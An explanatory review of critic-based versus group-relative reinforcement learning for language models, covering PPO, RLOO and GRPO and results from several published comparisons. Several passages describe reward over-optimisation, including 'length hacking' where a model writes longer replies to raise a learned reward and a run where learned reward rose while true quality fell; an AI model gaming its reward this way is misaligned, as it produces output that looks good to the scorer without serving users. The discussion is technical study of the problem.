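# Group-relative versus critic-based reinforcement learning for aligning language models: what the comparisons show

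## How critic-based and group-relative training work

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, a second network or a checking program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A raw score is not a reliable measure of how good a reply is, because the same score can be excellent on a hard prompt and mediocre on an easy one. Most methods therefore subtract an expected score from the observed one. Researchers disagree about how to estimate the expected score.

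Critic-based methods train an extra network, the critic, to predict the expected score. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Group-relative methods have no critic. They sample several replies to the same prompt and estimate the expected score from the scores of that group. The main examples are REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and a GRPO variant, Dr. GRPO.

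In the early years of reinforcement learning for language models, the dominant method was PPO, which uses a critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, trace the shift away from critics to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO. After its release, most open-source developers dropped the critic to save memory, to simplify their code and because its predictions were unreliable. Researchers have since reported strong results against GRPO with newer critic-based methods, which revived the debate over whether a critic is needed. Some researchers now consider it unnecessary for language models, while others think it is worth using when developers train it well. Wei and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the task and on the number of replies used for each update.

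### Where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that already follows instructions. Annotators read pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a network called the reward model on these comparisons. In the usual formulation the reward model gives two replies the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and training fits the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

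$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

This formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change its result. The scores therefore rank replies to the same prompt but have no fixed zero point across prompts.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model can learn during training to produce replies that score well without being good. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats this over-optimisation as a persistent risk of RLHF. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy called the reference model.

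Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. It may compare the final line of a maths solution with the known result, or run generated code against tests, and it usually returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers often weaken or remove the KL penalty because a correct verifier leaves less to exploit (Lambert, *Lecture 3*, slides accompanying the book).

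Comparisons of critic-based and group-relative training use both reward models and verifiers, because the same algorithms run on either. This scope is broader than "alignment" in the narrow sense of fitting a model to human preferences, which would limit the subject to RLHF. Findings from one kind of reward may not carry over to the other, because a verifier gives a coarse score that is usually right, while a reward model gives a graded score with errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

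### Why methods subtract a baseline

The language model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. At each step $t$ the policy sees a state $s_t$, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and takes an action $a_t$, the next token. One complete sampled reply is a trajectory. PPO, RLOO and GRPO all build on the same expression for the direction in which to move the parameters, the policy gradient:

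$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that would make the sampled token more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ multiplies this term, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero produces no change. In the simplest useful version, the advantage is $R-b$, the reward of the whole reply minus a baseline $b$.

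Subtracting a baseline does not change the gradient on average, provided that the baseline does not depend on which action the policy sampled. The reason is short. The baseline's contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

since the probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are.

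The baseline changes how far single samples scatter around the average gradient. Suppose a policy can give only two replies to a prompt, A with reward 11 and B with reward 10, and picks each half the time. If its one parameter is the log-odds of A, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A contributes 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and a sample of B contributes 10 × (−0.5) = −5. These average to the correct gradient, 0.25, but each sample is off by 5.25, and the B samples have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, A contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample gives the true gradient. Real policies have far more than two possible replies, and some scatter always remains, but the baseline still removes the part of the reward that any reply to the prompt would have earned.

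This scatter is the variance of the gradient estimate. Bias is a different fault, a systematic error that remains after averaging over any number of samples. Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of a gradient estimate from $B$ trajectories as

$$\lVert\text{bias}\rVert^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{B}$$

where the variance is that of a single trajectory's estimate. More sampling shrinks only the variance term. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider bias the more harmful of the two, because it can settle training on a poor solution however much data there is.

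Long replies also make it hard to tell which tokens deserve credit or blame, because a reply may run to thousands of tokens and receive only one score at the end. This is known as the credit assignment problem. A critic can help by estimating how well a reply is going before the reward arrives.

### One training step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017) designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and language model developers later adopted it with few changes. At the start of a training step, the training code draws a batch of prompts, generates replies with the current policy, and stores the probability that the policy gave each token. The policy that generated the replies is called the "old" policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ because the policy being trained changes during the step.

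Scoring comes next. The reward model or verifier gives each reply a single reward $R$, which the code assigns to the last token $T$. In RLHF the code also charges every token for its departure from the reference model, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\quad\text{for } t<T,\qquad r_T=R-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_T\mid s_T)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_T\mid s_T)}$$

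The critic $V_\phi$ then takes the same replies as input and predicts, at every token, the total reward still to come. It is usually about the same size as the policy, and developers often start it as a copy of the reward model or the instruction-tuned model.

From the rewards and the predictions the code computes an advantage for every token by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues had worked out in 2015. Its building block is the temporal-difference residual

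$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models, and the value after the last token is 0. The residual measures how much the outlook improved when the policy wrote token $t$. If the critic put the chance of success at 40 per cent before the token and at 50 per cent after it, the residual is 0.1.

The residual relies on the critic twice, for the prediction before the token and for the prediction after it. Using the later prediction in place of the reward that actually followed is called bootstrapping. One can bootstrap later, by waiting $k$ steps before trusting the critic:

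$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j}\,r_{t+j}\Big)-V_\phi(s_t)+\gamma^k V_\phi(s_{t+k})$$

A larger $k$ puts more observed reward and less prediction into the estimate. GAE takes a weighted average over all values of $k$, with weights that fall by a factor $\lambda$ from each to the next, and the average simplifies to

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}}=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

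At $\lambda=0$, the advantage estimate is just the one-step residual $\delta_t$. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed reward from token $t$ onward minus $V_\phi(s_t)$. The critic then serves only as a baseline, so its errors cause no bias. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the estimate has less variance, and Schulman and colleagues show that it is biased only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical setting for language models.

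The code now updates the policy. It would be wasteful to discard the replies after one small adjustment, so PPO makes several passes over the same batch, typically two to four. After the first adjustment the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the replies. The ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

corrects for the mismatch, and the clipped objective limits how far the ratio can profitably move:

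$$J^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[C(\rho_t,\hat A_t)\right],\qquad C(\rho,A)=\begin{cases}\min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon)\,A & \text{if } A\ge 0\\ \max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon)\,A & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

Equivalently, $C$ is the smaller of two products: the advantage times the ratio, and the advantage times the ratio clipped to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20 per cent more likely than it was at sampling, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 20 per cent less likely. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the token still contributes to the gradient, which can reverse the change. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound because taking the minimum ignores changes in the ratio only when they would improve the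 objective.

The critic learns from the same batch by minimizing the squared error $(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2$, where the target $\hat V_t$ is either the reward that followed token $t$ or the GAE estimate added to the critic's earlier prediction. The updated policy then generates a new batch of replies, and the cycle repeats.

In the robot tasks used to test GAE, a reward can arrive at every time step, but a language model usually receives its score only at the last token. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeepSeekMath* that this makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. They proposed GRPO partly for this reason and partly because storing and training a second network of the policy's size takes a lot of memory and compute.

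### RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO

In a group-relative training step, the model generates a group of $G$ replies to each of $P$ prompts, for a batch size of $B=P\times G$ trajectories. The reward model or verifier scores every reply. The algorithm then computes one advantage per reply directly from the scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of its group, without a critic.

RLOO compares each reply with the average of the others:

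$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

RLOO leaves a reply's own reward out of its baseline. The other replies are sampled independently, so the baseline does not depend on the reply being judged, and the gradient estimate is unbiased. In its standard form, RLOO uses the plain policy gradient, without a probability ratio or clipping, and subtracts the KL penalty from the whole reply's reward before computing the advantage.

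GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

It keeps PPO's clipped objective and applies $\hat A_i$ to every token of reply $i$. The KL penalty sits in the objective as a separate term, so that it does not enter the advantage:

$$J^{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(C(\rho_{i,t},\hat A_i)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

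Here $C$ is the clipped term from PPO and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in reply $i$. Dividing by $T_i$ makes a token in a long reply count for less than a token in a short one. Lambert notes that this division comes from common coding practice and is not part of the formal derivation of the objective. In the original experiments, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 replies per question and made one policy update per batch. The ratio equals 1 at the first update, so clipping had no effect in these experiments and matters only when developers reuse a batch.

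Shao and colleagues also say that group comparison suits reward models, since reward models learn from comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Subtracting the group mean removes any constant that the reward model adds for a given prompt. A critic can also remove this constant, but has to learn it first.

Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

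The group mean includes the reply's own reward, which might seem to spoil the unbiased baseline. The damage is only a change of scale. Lambert shows with a few lines of algebra that

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,\hat A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$$

so Dr. GRPO's average gradient points in the same direction as RLOO's and is shorter by the factor $(G-1)/G$. That factor is 3/4 for groups of four and 63/64 for groups of 64. Common optimisers largely cancel a constant factor of this kind. As estimates of the advantage, RLOO and Dr. GRPO are therefore the same method, and what remains between them in practice is the clipping and the handling of the KL penalty.

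### Four replies to one prompt

If the policy writes four replies to a maths problem and the verifier accepts one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$.

| Method | Advantage of the correct reply | Advantage of each wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 | −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
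| RLOO | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33 |

The GRPO figures use the population standard deviation. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, gives 1.5 for the correct reply and −0.5 for each wrong one. With either formula, the correct reply has three times the weight of a wrong one, in the opposite direction, and within a single prompt the methods differ only in the size of the step.

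GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ in how they weight successes across prompts. If two of four replies to a second problem are correct, each correct reply has an advantage of 1 under GRPO and 0.5 under Dr. GRPO. The lone success on the first, harder problem therefore has 1.73 times as much weight under GRPO and 1.5 times as much under Dr. GRPO. For a lone success, the difference between the methods grows with group size. One success in sixteen has an advantage of 3.87 under GRPO and 0.94 under Dr. GRPO, compared with 1 and 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group.

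Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. Lambert reports this as the reason for removing the division, but cautions that a prompt with one success among many failures may be the one the policy can learn most from. When a reward model gives graded scores, the division can also magnify differences that are only noise.

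When all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. If GRPO includes a KL term, that term still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but it does so regardless of whether the answers are right. Groups with identical rewards are common on very easy or very hard problems. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ replies will be all right or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. At $p=0.05$, that is 81 per cent for groups of four, 44 per cent for groups of 16 and 4 per cent for groups of 64. Larger groups waste fewer prompts but require more replies for each.

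Critic-based training can learn from a prompt even when all the sampled replies get the same reward. If the critic predicts 0.25 for a prompt and the only sampled reply gets a reward of 0, the first token has an advantage of −0.25 at $\lambda=1$. On a prompt that the policy never solves, an accurate critic will predict close to 0, so critic-based training also learns little from the final reward.

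### Credit within a single reply

Take the successful reply from the example and divide it into three steps. Before the first step the critic predicts 0.25, which happens to match the group's success rate. After a sensible opening the prediction rises to 0.4, and after the decisive step to 0.8. The last step writes out the answer and earns the reward of 1. With no KL penalty and no discount, GAE gives these advantages:

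| Step | Critic's prediction before the step | Residual | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Decisive step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| Writing out the answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

GRPO would give all three steps an advantage of 1.73, and Dr. GRPO would give them all 0.75. With a critic, the advantage differs between steps. The last step has a small advantage at every value of $\lambda$, because the reply was already likely to succeed by then.

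The columns also show the effect of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the opening has the largest advantage, because success was least expected at that point. Its advantage includes credit for everything that went well afterwards, including the decisive step. This extra credit averages out over many replies, but in a single reply it is noise. At $\lambda=0$ each step gets credit only for the improvement that directly followed it, so the decisive step has the largest advantage. The column for 0.95 is close to the one for 1 because the reply has only three steps. Over thousands of tokens, the same setting relies far more on the critic.

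The difference is clearer when a reply fails. If the three predictions stay the same but the last step contains a mistake, the reward is 0 and GRPO assigns −0.58 to every step, including the two sound ones. At $\lambda=1$ the critic-based advantages are −0.25, −0.4 and −0.8. These penalize the mistake most, but they also penalize the earlier steps. At $\lambda=0$ the advantages are 0.15, 0.4 and −0.8, so the sound steps are rewarded even though the reply failed, which is possible only with bootstrapping.

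These advantages depend on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.9 after the opening of the successful reply, where 0.4 would have been accurate, then at $\lambda=0$ the opening would have an advantage of 0.65 and the decisive step −0.1, so training would discourage the step that solved the problem. At $\lambda=1$, the opening would keep its advantage of 0.75 and the decisive step's would fall from 0.6 to 0.1. That is a worse estimate for this one reply, but the error shifts the advantage of every possible continuation by the same amount, so it cancels on average. Errors in the critic add variance when it serves only as a baseline, but they cause bias when bootstrapping feeds its predictions into the estimate.

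Critic-based methods such as PPO can give each token its own credit from a single trajectory, but they require training a second large network, whose predictions can be wrong. Group-relative methods such as GRPO don't need a critic, but they need several trajectories per prompt and give every token in a reply the same credit. With 64 trajectories, PPO can cover 64 prompts at one reply each, while GRPO can cover four at 16 replies each.

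PPO with a reward model keeps four networks in memory (policy, critic, reference model and reward model), while GRPO omits the critic and keeps three. With a verifier and no KL penalty, GRPO needs only the policy, so adding a critic doubles the number of networks. A critic therefore adds the most memory, relative to the other networks, in the settings where developers have most often dropped it.

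GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit when only the final result is scored. Shao and colleagues also describe a version in which a separate reward model scores each reasoning step. This version normalises the step scores across the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for steps that end at or after that token. Different tokens can then receive different credit without a critic, but the method requires a reliable reward model for individual steps.

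### Critic-free methods without a group

"Critic-free" covers more methods than "group-relative", though many papers use the terms interchangeably. REINFORCE, the oldest critic-free method, can work with one reply per prompt. Lambert lists two simple baselines for it: the average reward over the whole batch and a moving average of recent rewards. Neither baseline needs a critic or compares replies to the same prompt.

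A batch-average baseline does not adjust for how hard each prompt is. Suppose half the prompts in a batch are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.1. The batch average is 0.5, so a failure on a hard prompt has an advantage of −0.5 and a success on an easy prompt has an advantage of 0.5, even though both outcomes were expected. Baselines that match each prompt's own success rate would give −0.1 and 0.1. The batch average still leaves the gradient correct on average (apart from the slight effect of including each reply's own reward), but it removes less of the variance. It takes less computation, since it requires neither a critic nor repeated sampling for each prompt.

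PPO can draw several replies per prompt and still take its baseline from the critic, so repeated sampling alone does not make a method group-relative.

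## Preference-training results and the case for dropping the critic

Whether a critic is worth having depends on how much variance it removes from the gradient estimate and how much memory, computation and bias it adds. PPO was developed on robot tasks and Atari games, where a policy usually starts from random parameters and can collect rewards throughout an episode. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that RLHF differs in both respects and that language models do better without a critic. Their experiments at the AI company Cohere are the founding study for this view, and developers at Hugging Face and NVIDIA later built on them.

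### The argument against a critic

A language model enters RLHF after pretraining and instruction tuning, so it already writes sensible text. Ahmadian and colleagues measured how far this narrows its choices. In their Llama model, after the first token of a reply, the most probable next token had about 60 per cent of the probability at each step, and the top 16 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, had about 90 per cent. They infer that gradient estimates in RLHF already have fairly low variance, so reducing it further with a critic's predictions does not justify the bias those predictions introduce.

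The measurement doesn't fully support the inference. If the most likely token has a probability of 60 per cent at each of 60 steps, the most likely full reply has a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion. The policy therefore still samples from an enormous number of replies, and the variance of the gradient depends on how much their rewards differ. Token probabilities don't measure that difference, so the argument needs evidence from the training experiments.

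The second part of the argument is that a reward model scores only complete replies, and adding a token changes the text in a fully predictable way. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole reply as a single action that receives one reward, which leaves no intermediate states for a critic to evaluate. The only baseline needed is the expected reward for the prompt, which RLOO estimates from the other replies to that prompt. That estimate always reflects the current policy, whereas a critic has to be updated continually as the policy changes.

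There is also a mathematical reason to think that comparing replies is enough. The usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, has a known best policy $\pi^*$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, use the fact that for every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ this policy satisfies

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log Z(x)$$

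The right-hand side depends on the prompt but not on the reply, so at the optimum all replies to a prompt have the same reward once the KL penalty is subtracted. Training can reach this point by removing differences in this penalized reward between replies, without learning the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$, which a perfect critic would predict from the prompt. Sun and colleagues show that RLOO works this way. Its gradient equals that of a squared-error loss that fits differences in $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between replies to the differences in their rewards.

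The identity determines where training should end, but not how many samples it takes to get there. A critic might still speed up learning by showing which tokens to change. Sun and colleagues note that their framework does not extend to PPO, because the framework works on whole replies and cannot assign credit to single tokens.

A critic also takes up memory and training time, and it adds settings that RLOO does not have, such as $\lambda$ and the critic's learning rate. These drawbacks are reason enough to reject the critic if it does not improve quality.

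### The Cohere experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues used two standard preference datasets, TL;DR (Reddit posts to summarise) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless, or HH (conversations with an assistant). They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on both, and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama on HH only. For each pairing of model and dataset, every reinforcement learning method used the same reward model.

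They then had GPT-4 compare the trained model's replies with reference replies for 1,000 test prompts. The reference replies were the ones supplied with TL;DR and the ones annotators had preferred in HH. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the trained model's reply. The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or replies generated during training.

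| Method | Source of the baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, with λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 replies per prompt | The other reply | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 replies per prompt | The other three replies | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
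| DPO | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With four replies per prompt, RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points in the three settings. On HH with Pythia, though, RLOO did 3.9 points better with two replies than with four.

The intermediate methods help show where the gap comes from. Vanilla policy gradient trains a critic, but uses it only as a baseline and drops PPO's clipping and probability ratio. Moving from PPO to vanilla policy gradient gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average of rewards, and treating the reply as one action, gained another 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Comparing four replies to the same prompt added the remaining 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8.

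On HH with Llama, nearly two-thirds of RLOO's lead over PPO appeared with the critic still in place. RLOO led vanilla policy gradient, which used the critic only as a baseline, by 7.5, 7.3 and 11.8 points. That is still a clear advantage, but RLOO also learned from four replies per prompt. PPO and vanilla policy gradient can use several replies per prompt too, but the experiment did not test this.

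### The lambda and clipping tests

Ahmadian and colleagues also changed PPO one part at a time, using Llama on HH. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and higher values gave higher reward during training. This supports their view that bootstrapping does harm in this setting. The best run, at $\lambda=1$, still used a critic as a baseline, so the result does not show that a critic is harmful in that role.

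Turning off PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference. The objective clipped less than 5 per cent of the time on average, which suggests that the policy changed slowly from one batch to the next. Removing the probability ratio as well, at $\lambda=1$, either left the reward unchanged or improved it slightly.

Ahmadian and colleagues do not state the value of $\lambda$ in the PPO runs behind the main experiment's win rates. It was probably below 1, although this is an inference from the published numbers. If it had been 1, those runs would have differed from vanilla policy gradient only in the clipping and the ratio, which made almost no difference in these tests. The 20.3-point gap on HH with Llama would then be hard to explain.

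PPO depends heavily on its critic even when $\lambda$ is close to 1. At $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{59}$, or about 5 per cent, in the advantage of the first token in a 60-token reply. The critic's predictions make up the rest of the estimate. A poorly trained critic could therefore distort the policy's training on the start of a reply, while RLOO, which applies the full reward to every token, could still learn normally.

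### Very short replies

PPO trailed RLOO by the most on HH with Llama, where its replies were also very short. They averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and about 60 for RLOO. The PPO model's full reply to a question about why it hurts to stretch too hard was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model's reply made the same point, but also explained the cause and advised stretching gradually.

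For HH, the judge's instructions put such short answers at a disadvantage. Ahmadian and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful, although the dataset also concerns harmlessness, and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers anyway. For TL;DR, they told GPT-4 that a good summary is precise and concise, and the gap between PPO and RLOO was smallest on that dataset. They did not check GPT-4's choices against human ratings.

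The judge cannot fully explain the result, because PPO also did worse on test prompts when scored by the reward model, whose score it was trained to maximise. The result on HH with Llama therefore looks more like a training run that went wrong than a measure of what critics can achieve. The published win rates do not include the model before reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether PPO improved it at all.

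The settings give only a partial explanation. PPO and vanilla policy gradient had two candidate learning rates and RLOO had three, but all the methods ended up with the same one. They also used the same KL penalty strength and took two gradient steps per batch. The training description does not say how the critic was initialised or whether it was trained before policy updates began. Both choices could affect PPO considerably, but they don't apply to RLOO, which has no critic.

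### A second comparison on TL;DR

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) checks these results. The company maintains TRL, an open-source library for training language models, and in June 2024 it added an RLOO trainer based on the Cohere work. It tested the trainer against its own PPO implementation on TL;DR, using Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge.

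With two replies per prompt, the larger RLOO model won 78.7 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries. Hugging Face describes this as competitive with PPO and better than DPO. RLOO used 50 to 70 per cent less GPU memory than PPO, depending on model size, and ran twice as fast with the smaller model and up to three times as fast with the larger one.

Hugging Face's RLOO score was 4.5 points above Cohere's for the same number of replies per prompt. If its PPO score was close to 78.7 per cent, PPO improved much more, by roughly 11 points over Cohere's 67.6. The simplest explanation is that the gap shrank because PPO was better trained. This is an inference, since Hugging Face did not rerun the Cohere code. It also started from a different group's instruction-tuned model and reward model, which could have raised both scores.

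The task matters too. In the Cohere study, RLOO with two replies per prompt led PPO by 6.6 points on TL;DR and by 30.2 on HH with Llama. Hugging Face did not test HH, so it could not have reproduced the largest gap or the 16-token replies that accompanied it. Its results show that PPO need not trail by much on TL;DR, but not whether the same is true on HH.

A numerical problem in the TRL trainer put RLOO at a disadvantage. The trainer keeps PPO's clipped loss but applies it to whole replies, so the clipping ratio is the product of the ratios for all the tokens. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, but in bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, small rounding errors in the token probabilities multiply. In one short example the ratio came out at about 12, and clipping removed the whole reply from the gradient. Hugging Face found that RLOO lost 20 to 40 per cent of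 its batch this way, while PPO, which clips token by token, lost about 3 per cent. RLOO therefore matched PPO while learning from fewer of its replies, and a corrected version might have outperformed PPO.

Removing the critic probably doesn't account for all of the memory saving. A critic of the policy's size needs about as much memory as the policy, because both require gradients and optimiser data as well as parameters. Removing it can therefore save at most half of the total, and less once the reward and reference models are counted. The saving of up to 70 per cent probably also reflects other differences between the two TRL implementations, and the speed figures may too.

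### PPO and RLOO on a 70B model

Both studies used models of at most 7 billion parameters. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO, PPO and a method they call REINFORCE, which is a form of RLOO because it samples four replies per prompt and uses the leave-one-out baseline. PPO and RLOO used the same reward model, which scored 94.1 per cent on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two replies.

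| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena Hard | Mean reply length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Best DPO variant | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| RLOO | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

All three benchmarks use a version of GPT-4 as the judge. MT Bench scores answers out of 10, and the other two measure how often the judge prefers the model's answer to an older GPT-4 model's. RLOO scored higher than PPO on all three, by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval and 26.4 on Arena Hard. Its replies were 19 per cent longer than PPO's, but the AlpacaEval score is corrected for length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

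*HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes the difference to the critic, whose estimates can introduce bias and instability. The training records fit that explanation. PPO was unstable enough that the researchers saved a checkpoint every two steps. The best checkpoint in the first round came at step 26 of 57, and they started a second round from it. Their grid for PPO had 75 combinations of learning rate, KL penalty and batch size, compared with eight for RLOO, so too little tuning is an unlikely explanation for PPO's result, although the grid did not include $\lambda$.

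However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the critic. The researchers report that RLOO drew four times as many replies per training step as PPO, and its best version came at step 95. The full RLOO run also used more computation, 64 node-hours to PPO's 50. PPO gained only 2.9 points on Arena Hard over the starting model, which is within the margin of error. As in the Cohere study, the comparison is between a successful RLOO run and a PPO run that achieved little, so it can't show whether PPO with a well-functioning critic would have matched RLOO.

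MT Bench adds little to the case because the researchers used it to choose which saved version of each model to report. Sun and colleagues also found that its scores fluctuated widely during training while their own measure of quality rose steadily.

### Critic-free methods also differ from one another

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, 2025) introduced a critic-free method that normalises each reply's advantage over the whole batch and borrows clipping and a per-token KL penalty from PPO. In the January 2025 version, Hu compared it with both PPO and GRPO on general prompts, using a reward model trained on preference pairs, and the results differed from those above.

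GRPO did worst in this comparison. The model earned more reward by writing longer replies, a form of over-optimisation that Hu calls length hacking, and the problem was smaller with PPO and REINFORCE++. The evidence is training curves, without win rates or human ratings, so it concerns stability more than final quality. Still, a critic-based method did better than a group-relative one with a learned reward, which is unexpected given the Cohere and NVIDIA results.

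GRPO's weakness may come from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify noise in graded scores. With a reward model trained on mathematics, Hu found that REINFORCE++ and RLOO both gained more reward than GRPO for the same movement away from the reference model. RLOO also compares replies within a group but does not divide by the standard deviation, which points to the division as the cause. With rule-based rewards, where such noise does not arise in the same way, REINFORCE++ and GRPO performed about equally.

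Hu also found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 70,000 samples took 60 hours with PPO and 42 with REINFORCE++. The critic-free method was therefore about 1.4 times as fast, a much smaller gain than the two- to threefold speed-up in TRL. The speed advantage depends on the code and on how many replies each method samples. In the NVIDIA experiment, sampling the extra replies took more time than dropping the critic saved.

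Removing the critic does not guarantee stable training. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA compared RLOO with their own critic-free variant, which turns the rewards in a group into probabilities before comparing them. They used a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the "ground truth" for quality instead of relying on public benchmarks. They trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models directly on its scores, then counted how often it preferred the trained models' replies to those of the starting model. At 70 billion parameters, on test prompts from the same source as the training prompts, it preferred the RLOO model's replies in 78.5 per cent of comparisons and the variant's in 85.7 per cent. RLOO's training collapsed partway through, while the variant's remained stable.

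They then repeated the experiment in a more realistic form, with a reward model trained on examples of the ground-truth model's preferences. RLOO's win rate at 70 billion parameters fell to 52.6 per cent, hardly better than the starting model. The learned reward kept rising while the ground-truth score fell. There was no PPO run, so the results don't show which of the two families is better. They do show that changing only the reward model can shift RLOO's win rate by 26 points, which is more than its lead over PPO in most of the comparisons above.

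### GRPO's original evidence

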